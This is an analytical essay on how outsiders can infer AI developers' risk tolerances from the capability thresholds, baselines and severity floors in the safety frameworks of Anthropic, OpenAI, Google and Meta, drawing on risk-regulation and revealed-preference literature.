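# Inferring AI developers' risk tolerances from their thresholds for the same hazard

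## What a threshold says and what it leaves out

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, publish safety frameworks. These list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and describe the precautions the company will take once a model has them. The main hazards they cover are models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks, speed up AI research, or slip out of human control. For each hazard, a company picks a level of ability at which it will act, but it rarely states how much risk it will accept.

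The gap is easiest to see in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no figure for the acceptable probability of such harm. It promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk without specifying whether that means one chance in a thousand per year or one in a million. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance.

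The other three companies don't state an accepted probability either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, but doesn't specify a number of deaths or dollars. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both refer to an "acceptable level", or a close variant, without giving a number. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Meta does publish one pair of percentages as an illustration. On a test of requests related to biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks on its safeguards. These figures measure how a safeguard performs on a test, and converting them into a probability of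 mass death would require several more assumptions that Meta doesn't supply.

### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a written level of model ability at which a developer says it must strengthen safeguards or take other steps, called the response. One of OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The written response is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this threshold. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold.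 The August announcement describes in detail what the model might be able to do and what OpenAI had changed, but it does not estimate how likely a severe attack was before or after the changes.

The remaining terms are easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented.

Suppose that 100 people with some laboratory training try each year to make and release a known pathogen. With the tools of 2021, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. That situation is the baseline for comparison. OpenAI uses 2021 for its biological threshold, but other developers choose differently. With an AI model that has no safeguards, each person's chance rises to 5 in 10,000. The uplift is the increase from using the model, here 4 in 10,000.

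Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards. In this example it is 100 × 4/10,000 = 0.04 extra attacks a year, or one every 25 years on average. Suppose the developer then adds refusals and monitoring that prevent nine in ten of these people from getting useful help. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place, is 0.004 extra attacks a year, or one every 250 years on average.

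Marginal risk is what a model adds to the risk that other available models already pose. If a rival has released an equally helpful model with no safeguards, the 100 people can use that one, and the new model's marginal risk is close to zero even if its developer takes no precautions. Its inherent risk, measured against 2021, is unchanged. In a crowded market, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is limited.

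A developer's risk tolerance is the greatest likelihood and severity of harm it is willing to accept. A developer that would accept one extra attack per century, killing a few thousand people, would release the guarded model in the example but not the unguarded one. Stating a tolerance requires both a likelihood and a severity, but OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths comes without a likelihood. The figure is the smallest harm that OpenAI classes as severe in its framework, and OpenAI does not say that it would accept harm of that size.

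The definition also assumes that a developer has a fixed limit on the risk it will accept, which may be wrong. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified, and Google writes of "balancing safety with innovation". A company that weighs risks against benefits might accept more risk from a more useful model, in which case an outsider should expect to find a range of tolerances rather than a single number.

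### The four frameworks

Anthropic's policy is the most recently revised of those compared here. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the fourth update since a complete rewrite in February. Its core is a table with four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings (systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe), and automated research and development. The table has no row for cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it recommends that the whole industry do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, so only the company's own plan is a response in the sense used here. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy,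 decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment.

Anthropic publishes these assessments in Risk Reports every three to six months. On its page of current and past versions, Anthropic (2026) says the reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. The policy itself requires a reasoned account of the overall level of risk but sets no numerical limit on it.

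The current version of OpenAI's framework, Version 2, is the oldest of the four. It dates from 15 April 2025 and sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A Critical capability could open a qualitatively new route, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, even if it plans no release. Some hazards that other companies treat as central, including a model that acts for long periods without human direction, are on a separate list of research topics that have no High or Critical thresholds. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which expressly includes "accepting any residual risks".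 A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

It is uncertain how long version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework will remain the reference. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. But in August the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working out how to codify the safety documentation that it thinks should precede further training runs. Anyone quoting one of the four frameworks, especially OpenAI's, should look for a newer version first.

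Google's framework is version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. It covers the widest range of hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale; and a combined area for machine-learning research and misalignment. The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For weapons and misalignment, this version adds lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, to catch harm that is "significant but not severe". Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the Critical levels so that a model does not pass a Critical level unnoticed between tests. This gap is a safety buffer, a deliberate distance between the level that prompts action and the level believed dangerous. Google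 does not name the office that accepts the residual risk, referring only to "the appropriate governance function".

Under its framework, Google considers a model that reaches none of the levels to pose an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. So although Google gives no number for its risk tolerance, outsiders can infer that it accepts whatever risk it believes a model just below a threshold poses.

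Version 2 of Meta's framework (April 2026) starts from the outcomes Meta wants to prevent. Meta lists catastrophes in three areas (chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI systems), describes threat scenarios that could lead to each, and assesses how far a model would contribute to them. A model is rated "moderate or lower" if it could not contribute substantially to any scenario, and "high" if deploying it could. It is rated "critical" if continued development alone could contribute substantially to a scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one in a way that Meta cannot mitigate. Before Meta releases a high or critical model, safeguards must reduce its risk to that of a moderate one. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level and decide on deployment.

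OpenAI and Google both use the word "critical", but for levels with different consequences. Reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold can stop development. Google's Critical Capability Levels for weapons and cyberattacks call for protecting the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) and for safeguards before external release, which puts them closer to OpenAI's High threshold. A comparison therefore has to match levels by what a model can do and what the company does in response, rather than by name.

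### The question

If two developers act at different points on the same hazard, one may accept more risk than the other. The people who would bear the harm have some interest in knowing whether this is so, since they are mostly outside these companies and have no part in the decision. The developers do not state how much risk they accept, so outsiders have to infer it. An implied tolerance is a risk tolerance inferred from a threshold and the response it triggers.

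A developer that adds safeguards later than another does not necessarily accept more risk. Suppose two developers would each accept one extra attack per century. The first believes that 100 people a year would attempt an attack and estimates that its model, without safeguards, would lead to one extra attack every 25 years, so it adds safeguards. The second believes that only 10 people a year would try. It estimates one extra attack every 250 years for an identical model, so it releases the model without safeguards. The second developer acts later with the same tolerance because it has a different risk model, the set of beliefs that links a model's ability to the likelihood and size of harm. A different baseline, severity floor or safety buffer could produce a similar gap.

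Matching thresholds can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose both developers agree on the figure of 100 people and act at the same level of ability, but one developer's safeguards stop nine in ten of those people and the other's stop half. The second developer leaves a residual risk of 0.02 attacks a year, or one in 50 years. That is five times what the first leaves, but the wording of the thresholds would not reveal the difference.

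So the comparison has to cover more than the thresholds. It runs in this order:

1. Work out what reasoning leads from a threshold and its response to an implied tolerance, and which assumptions that reasoning needs.
2. Put the four frameworks into a comparable form, including their severity floors and baselines.
3. Compare the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a hazard that all four companies cover.
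4. Do the same for cyberattacks, where Anthropic's table has no threshold.
5. Turn to automated AI research and loss of control, where the companies differ even on what to measure.
6. Look at what each developer accepts after a model has crossed a threshold, since the residual risk depends on it.
7. Put numbers on the implied tolerances, with the assumptions in plain view.
8. Test whether something other than tolerance explains the differences.
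9. Judge how much weight the result can bear.

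## The reasoning from a threshold to an implied tolerance

We can treat a model's ability in one hazardous area, such as biology, as a single number, c. R(c) is the extra harm per year that the developer believes a model of that ability would cause without extra safeguards. R is an expected value, or likelihood multiplied by severity, so a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people is 10 expected deaths a year. The developer's threshold is c∗, and its risk tolerance is T, in the same units as R.

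A developer that follows its framework will release any model below c∗ without extra safeguards, and so it accepts R(c) for every such model. If R rises with c, the largest risk it accepts in this way is that of a model just under the line, which is practically R(c∗). Its tolerance cannot be smaller than a risk it accepts, so:

T ≥ R(c∗)

The threshold therefore gives a lower bound on the developer's tolerance. Tolerance equals R(c∗) only if the developer set the threshold at the point where expected harm reaches the most it would accept. A developer with a tolerance of 20 deaths a year might keep a wide safety buffer and act when expected deaths reach 5 a year. An outside observer couldn't distinguish it from a developer with a tolerance of 5 and no buffer.

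An upper bound on a developer's tolerance requires different evidence. When a developer declines to release a model without safeguards, the risk without them may have exceeded its tolerance, or the safeguards may have been easy enough to add even if the risk was tolerable. A refusal is better evidence of a limit when the developer gives up a lot by refusing. Of the responses in the four frameworks, halting development comes closest to such a refusal.

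Counting harm as an expected value also hides the size of the attacks. A developer might accept 10 expected deaths a year from frequent small attacks but refuse the same 10 from a rare attack that could kill a million people. Some regulators explicitly make this distinction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the Dutch nuclear regulator sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, and that the limit falls with the square of the death toll. For an accident that kills 1,000, the limit is 1 in a billion, which is a hundred times stricter in expected deaths. No single value of T can describe a preference like that, so an implied tolerance in expected deaths should come with the size of attack it assumes.

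### The same calculation run forwards

Koessler and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI describe how a company could go from a tolerance to a threshold. The company first sets a risk threshold, which is a risk tolerance stated in advance. It then uses risk models to estimate the level of capability at which risk would exceed that limit, and sets its capability threshold there. It also uses the models to work out which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

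In symbols, the company starts from T and solves R(c∗) = T for c∗. An outsider starts from c∗ and calculates R(c∗) to recover T. The outsider's answer is right only if the company did something like the first calculation, and a company that never estimated the likelihood of harm has no R to recover. Koessler and colleagues doubted in 2024 that companies had done such a calculation. In their view, developers did not appear to have clear limits on the harm they would accept. When setting capability thresholds, developers seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely it was to do so.

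Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has worked out how much. Their example is a company whose release causes a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If the company has not worked out the risk, a tolerance can still be inferred, but it describes the risk the company takes on rather than a limit it chose.

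Even if a company followed their advice, its risk tolerance would be hard to infer from its capability threshold. They want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. A company might estimate that its capability threshold allows more risk than it meant to accept and keep the threshold anyway, either because the capability is very useful or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate.

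### What the inference assumes

Inferring T from c∗ requires five assumptions. All five matter when comparing two developers, and some matter even when considering only one.

- The outsider and the developer share a risk model. The calculation needs the developer's own R, which may differ from the best available estimate. If the developer believes that a model at its threshold would cause 5 extra deaths a year and the outsider believes 50, the outsider will infer a tolerance ten times too high.
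- Risk rises with ability. Suppose that expected harm peaks at 15 deaths a year for a middling model and falls to 10 at the threshold, perhaps because stronger models help defenders more than attackers. The developer has accepted 15, and a reading taken at the threshold misses it. Ability is also not really a single number. A model may be good at designing a pathogen and poor at troubleshooting laboratory work, so two models with the same test score can pose different risks.
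- The responses are comparable. If crossing c∗ leads only to a report to the board and the release goes ahead, the developer is still accepting unguarded risk above c∗. Safeguards leave residual risk too. If they prevent half the harm from a model whose inherent risk is three times R(c∗), the developer accepts 1.5 times R(c∗), which is more than the threshold alone would suggest.
- The developer placed the threshold deliberately. It might instead have chosen a level that it already had a test for, or copied a rival. R(c∗) would still measure the risk it lets through, but a gap between two such developers would say nothing about their attitudes to harm.
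- The developer follows its own rule. One that releases models above its threshold without the promised safeguards accepts more than R(c∗), and one that acts early, as OpenAI did with Astra, may accept less.

Evidence can partly settle whether developers placed their thresholds deliberately, since they sometimes explain their choices. It is harder to establish that they share a risk model, because two developers can disagree about the facts without either making a visible mistake.

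### Beliefs that look like tolerance

Suppose Developer A adds safeguards once its model would double the chance that an attack succeeds, while Developer B waits until its model would quadruple that chance. Both believe that attacks of this kind already cause 10 expected deaths a year, so doubling the chance would add 10 expected deaths a year and quadrupling it would add 30. If each threshold marks the most risk the developer would accept, these figures are their implied tolerances, and B tolerates three times as much added risk as A.

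Suppose that B believes the baseline is only 3.3 deaths a year. Quadrupling that adds three times 3.3, or about 10, so the two tolerances are equal even though neither framework's wording has changed. If B believes the baseline is 1 death a year, its implied tolerance is 3, and B is the more cautious developer even though it acts later.

More generally, if b is the baseline a developer believes in and k is the multiple at which it acts, then:

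R(c∗) = (k − 1) × b

An outsider can read k in the framework but usually has to guess b. Knowing only k, the outsider can't tell whether developer B tolerates more harm than developer A or expects less of it.

A modest disagreement about the baseline is enough to eliminate the difference in tolerance. The baseline is the product of guesses about how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed, and how many people a successful attack kills. If B's estimate of each is 30% lower than A's, B's baseline is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34% of A's, which is almost exactly the one third at which the difference disappears. Koessler and colleagues give good reasons to expect disagreements at least this large. Past incidents provide little data, so estimates depend mostly on modelling and expert judgement. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence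 about who might attack and what is vulnerable.

Thresholds expressed as multiples are particularly hard to interpret because they depend on a baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also find it unclear whether the baseline should include today's AI systems and, if so, whether it should count the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. Counting models that competitors are expected to release is riskier still, because every company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

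Economists face the same difficulty when they infer people's preferences from their choices, a method called revealed preference. Charles Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that choices people make under uncertainty may fit many different combinations of preferences and beliefs.

One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers often offer an even split, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski works out what six types of proposer would offer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs about which offers the second player will accept.

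| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Offer if selfish | Offer if equally concerned for both players |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer $50, and two of those four are selfish, so someone who sees only the offer can't tell which kind of proposer made it. A developer's capability threshold is like the offer, its risk tolerance is like the proposer's preferences, and its risk model is like the proposer's beliefs.

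Economists have typically taken the shortcut of assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski thinks this has contributed to a "crisis of credibility", because people forming beliefs face the same problems of limited data as the economists who study them. In earlier work on schooling, he showed that a researcher who is wrong about how young people form their expectations could conclude that young people do not care about the returns to education. An outsider who combines an independent estimate of attack risk with a developer's threshold takes the same shortcut, and could mistake an unusual belief about risk for indifference to it.

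Manski's remedy is to ask people for their beliefs, as probabilities or ranges of probabilities. For AI developers, this would mean publishing how many attacks and deaths they expect with and without a model. Where a developer hasn't done so, an outsider can try a range of plausible beliefs and report a range of tolerances. If each developer's baseline could be anywhere between 1 and 10 deaths a year, A's implied tolerance lies between 1 and 10 and B's lies between 3 and 30. These ranges overlap, so the thresholds alone are not enough to tell which developer is more tolerant. B is more tolerant if its baseline is more than a third of A's. This condition is much weaker than identical beliefs, and an outsider might sometimes have evidence for it.

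### When safeguards have a price

So far, a developer has acted when risk reached a fixed limit. It might instead act when the harm that safeguards prevent is worth more than they cost. Suppose that safeguards cost C dollars a year and prevent a fraction e of the expected harm, and that the developer values preventing one death at V dollars. It adds them once V × e × R(c) is at least C, which puts the threshold where:

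R(c∗) = C / (V × e)

Suppose A and B both value preventing a death at $10 million and both have safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm. A's safeguards cost $90 million a year, so A acts at 10 expected deaths. B's cost $270 million, so B acts at 30. These are the same implied tolerances as before, but the developers now agree on the baseline and the value of a life, so the whole gap comes from the price of safeguards. A's safeguards might be cheaper because A had already built the necessary filters for another product, or because few of its customers work in biology and it loses little business by refusing some of their requests.

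A low threshold may therefore reflect cheap safeguards. The lower bound still holds, since A accepts up to 10 extra deaths a year without safeguards. But A would accept 30 if its safeguards cost as much as B's, so 10 is not a fixed limit. V stays the same under this rule, and calculating it requires the cost and effectiveness of the safeguards as well as the threshold.

If safeguards get cheaper and the risk stays the same, a developer that weighs their cost against the risk lowers its threshold, while one with a fixed limit leaves it alone. In practice, it is hard to tell from a revised framework which rule a developer follows, because the revision may also reflect new evidence about risk and new pressure from competitors.

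Safety regulators often combine the two rules. Koessler and colleagues describe a common arrangement with two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

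Those two limits differ by a factor of 100, so it matters which one a capability threshold resembles. A threshold that triggers extra safeguards is more like the lower limit, where risk starts to require work, while one that stops development is closer to the upper limit. Treating the lower limit as the most risk a developer would accept could considerably understate its tolerance.

### Earlier attempts to infer accepted risk

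In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to establish how much risk society accepts from technology by using historical accident records. He reasoned that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial, error and correction, so the records should show what people find acceptable. He compared death rates with estimated benefits for mining and for activities such as driving and flying, and found that accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit. People also seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

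Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different results. Starr had treated a miner's entire wage as compensation for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the basic work, the cubic relationship became nearly linear. The data on voluntary activities best fitted a power of 1.8. The curve for involuntary risks depended on four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no benefit figure. Without it, the other three implied roughly a sixth power.

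Starr's inputs were just as uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electric power at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method. They concluded that the results were too sensitive to the assumptions and to how the data were handled. They also objected that accident records show actual risk, whereas people decide based on the risk they perceive at the time. This is the same problem as the unknown baseline b. Starr at least had counts of deaths to work from, whereas an outsider also has to estimate the deaths from AI-enabled attacks on the scale the frameworks describe.

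Another objection to Starr is that people put up with risks they do not find acceptable. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount how doubts about Starr's assumptions led Fischhoff and others to survey people directly, in a study published in 1978. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought current risks were too high. Their ratings of benefit had little systematic relationship to their ratings of existing risk, but did correlate with the levels of risk they said they would find acceptable.

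That group was small and unusual, but later surveys that Slovic and colleagues review also found that people consider the current risks of most activities unacceptably high.

The distinction between accepted and acceptable risk could also apply within an AI company. Koessler and colleagues expect a company's release decisions to depend partly on whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. Such a company might set a threshold higher than its own leaders think is right. An outsider could then correctly infer what the company accepts under competition but be wrong about what it would choose if its rivals agreed to the same limit.

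Even without competitors, an organization or a society may follow inconsistent limits on risk. Someone with a single tolerance for risk would pay about the same to save a year of life whatever the danger. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing premature death in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. The sample covers interventions that economists had analysed, whether or not anyone had adopted them, so it doesn't directly show what the country chose to pay for. But it fits the complaint in *Risk within reason* that society overreacts to some dangers, such as trace carcinogens, and virtually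 ignores others.

*Risk within reason* also warns that overspending on safety is likely when the people who bear a risk do not share the cost of reducing it. AI developers pay for safeguards while outsiders bear most of the harm, so by the same logic they would tend to spend too little.

An AI developer could easily have similar inconsistencies. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may inadvertently set thresholds at different levels of risk for different abilities. A developer's implied tolerances for risks from biological weapons and from cyberattacks therefore need to be calculated separately.

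Some organizations differ greatly in how much risk they tolerate. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of risk limits across industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A threefold gap between two AI developers would be small by comparison, even if it came entirely from a difference in risk tolerance.

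## Putting the four frameworks into comparable form

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, while Meta starts from harmful scenarios. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, capability thresholds are the most common kind for biological hazards. The Forum considers them a less direct gauge of risk than a limit on risk itself, but easier to measure.

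To compare thresholds written in such different ways, an outsider can break each one into seven fields:

1. Actor helped: the skill and resources of the people the model helps, or the model itself if it acts alone.
2. Task enabled: what the actor can then do, and how far that takes them towards an attack.
3. Strength of help: the exact words for how much difference the model makes.
4. Baseline: the situation without the model.
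5. Severity floor: the smallest harm that counts.
6. Response: what the company itself will do, leaving out what it recommends to others.
7. Risk judged: whether the company assesses the model before safeguards (inherent risk) or after them (residual risk).

These fields are used to estimate R(c∗), the expected harm at the threshold. The actor and task inform estimates of how many people might attempt an attack. The strength of help and the baseline inform estimates of how much more likely they are to succeed, and the severity floor informs estimates of how many people might die. The last two fields show whether the company accepts that risk as it stands or reduces it first.

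For each field, a coder should copy the company's words and note whether they come from the clause itself, from elsewhere in the document, or from the coder's own inference. Here is the result for OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons:

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Actor helped | Novices, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Clause |
| Task enabled | To "create known biological or chemical threats" | Clause |
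| Strength of help | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" the task | Clause |
| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | Clause |
| Severity floor | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | General definition |
| Response | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Same table |
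| Risk judged | Inherent for crossing the threshold, residual for release | Inference |

Even this fairly specific clause leaves room for argument. Help that raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 might be "meaningful", but few people would say it "enables" the novice to make a weapon. A coder who stresses "enables" will place the threshold much higher than one who stresses "meaningful", and will infer a higher tolerance. The minimum severity is also unclear, because the clause covers any known threat, including agents that would probably kill dozens of people rather than thousands.

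Google and Meta are more explicit about the last field. Google defines its Critical levels by the risk a model poses "absent mitigation measures", and Meta typically tests a version of the model without safeguards. But Meta's critical level depends partly on whether Meta can mitigate the risk, so it mixes inherent and residual risk. Anthropic's thresholds describe a model's abilities or how heavily people rely on it, while its Risk Reports analyse the risk that remains after safeguards.

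### Severity floors

OpenAI is the only one of the four to put figures on severity in its main framework. Anthropic mentions existential threats, which would suggest a far higher floor if they were a minimum rather than an example. Anthropic is more specific only for novel weapons, which must have the potential to match or exceed the consequences of COVID-19. Countries have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths, which is 3,500 times OpenAI's floor of "thousands" if that means at least 2,000. For known weapons, Anthropic requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

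Google distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but doesn't define either term in its glossary or give figures for them, so outsiders know only that severe harm is worse.

Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, but some of its scenarios sound milder. In one, attackers break into a company's network to demand a ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property, causing "significant financial loss". A coder who uses the general definition will record a much higher floor than one who uses the scenario. It is best to record both and use the one closest to the threshold in question.

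The law sets a lower threshold. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois legislation uses the same definition, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

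OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it introduced in May 2026 to cover its legal obligations, uses similar figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. The floor in OpenAI's main framework is at least 40 times the legal one in lives and, if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, at least 200 times in money.

A company can use both definitions without contradicting itself because they serve different purposes. The legal definition covers the risks the company must manage by law, while its own definition covers the risks it considers most serious. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to a separate compliance framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, that framework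 also uses figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion.

OpenAI's two documents also show that a severity floor may have little to do with where a company puts its threshold. The middle tier for weapons in the OpenAI governance document repeats the High threshold from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, so the same level of ability triggers action whether the floor is 50 deaths or thousands. An outsider who took the floor as the size of a typical attack would infer a tolerance 40 times higher from one document than from the other. A severity floor is better understood as a rule for which hazards to cover, and estimates of an attack's death toll should come from elsewhere.

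### Baselines

OpenAI measures how much a model helps with weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Google compares against a world without generative AI. The two baselines are similar in the AI they include, but Google gives no date, so its baseline presumably improves as other technology, such as laboratory robots and DNA synthesis, improves. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It states no baseline for known weapons.

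Meta uses three different baselines. When deciding whether to include an outcome in its framework, Meta asks whether people could achieve it without general-purpose AI. In several cyberattack scenarios, it compares cost and time with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". In its uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people, the control group can use existing AI models.

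Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a new or substantially modified model that Meta itself is developing. Taken literally, a baseline without frontier AI would therefore exclude Meta's new model but include every rival's models. Meta probably means something broader, but a coder should note the ambiguity.

A later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous. In the invented example from earlier, a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack with the tools of 2021 and a 5 in 10,000 chance with a new model. Suppose the best models of 2023 would give them a 2 in 10,000 chance, and the models available just before the new release would give them a 4 in 10,000 chance.

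| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Uplift | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 2 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Models available just before release | 4 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.25 |

A developer that acts when its model at least doubles the chance of success would add safeguards under the 2021 and 2023 baselines, but not under the latest one. If it always compares its models with the latest ones available, it may never act. For example, if eight successive models each raise the chance by a quarter, the chance ends up almost six times as high without any single model doubling it.

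The baseline also changes the tolerance that an outsider infers. A developer that acts when the chance is double its 2021 level acts at 2 in 10,000, which is 1 in 10,000 above that level. A developer that acts at double the 2023 level acts at 4 in 10,000, which is 3 in 10,000 above the 2021 level. The wording of the two thresholds differs only in the year, but the second allows three times as much added risk since 2021. An outsider should therefore restate thresholds against the same baseline before comparing them, which requires estimating how much the 2023 models had already raised the risk.

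### Pairing levels, ranking words and treating silence

It isn't always clear which levels to compare. Google has a Tracked level for weapons that could cause significant harm and a Critical level for those that could cause severe harm, and OpenAI's High threshold could correspond to either. If Google counts only attacks with more than 10,000 deaths as severe, its Tracked level covers many of the attacks that OpenAI calls severe. If Google's cutoff is 100 deaths, its Critical level is the closer match to OpenAI's High threshold.

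Google's Critical level is a reasonable default, since Google's response at that level resembles OpenAI's at High. But Google also requires a residual risk assessment before external release at its Tracked level, so a careful coder would repeat the comparison using Tracked to see whether the result changes.

The companies' own usage doesn't support ranking their adjectives, with "substantially" above "significantly" and both above "meaningfully". OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase" existing routes to severe harm, then uses "meaningful" in the biological clause for the same level. Meta defines its critical level partly by whether further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, but switches to "meaningfully contribute" when it applies that level to biological and chemical weapons. In its glossary, Meta explains that a model substantially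 contributes if it is "a material factor" in an outcome, which is not much more precise.

When comparing companies, a coder should treat the adjectives as equal unless the companies have defined them. Contrasts that a company draws within its own framework are better evidence. Meta says that a model "uniquely enables" an outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor", which is clearly a stronger condition than being a material factor. In April 2026, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as its main standard for high and critical models, so a model now needs to make less difference to meet the standard.

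Missing information can also mislead. For Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, a coder could borrow the 2023 baseline from the row on novel weapons, assume a world without AI, or leave the field blank. In the doubling example above, Anthropic would seem to accept three times as much added risk with the 2023 baseline as with a 2021 one. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but its compliance framework has two, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it would be wrong to record Anthropic as having no limit on that hazard. The safest entry is "not stated", with any guess in a separate column so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on it.

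### What earlier comparisons recorded

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It recorded which of nine elements each policy contained. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, for example, and eight had conditions for halting development. METR also quotes many of the thresholds side by side, so the comparison is a convenient source for their wording. But the nine elements do not include stated tolerances, severity floors or baselines.

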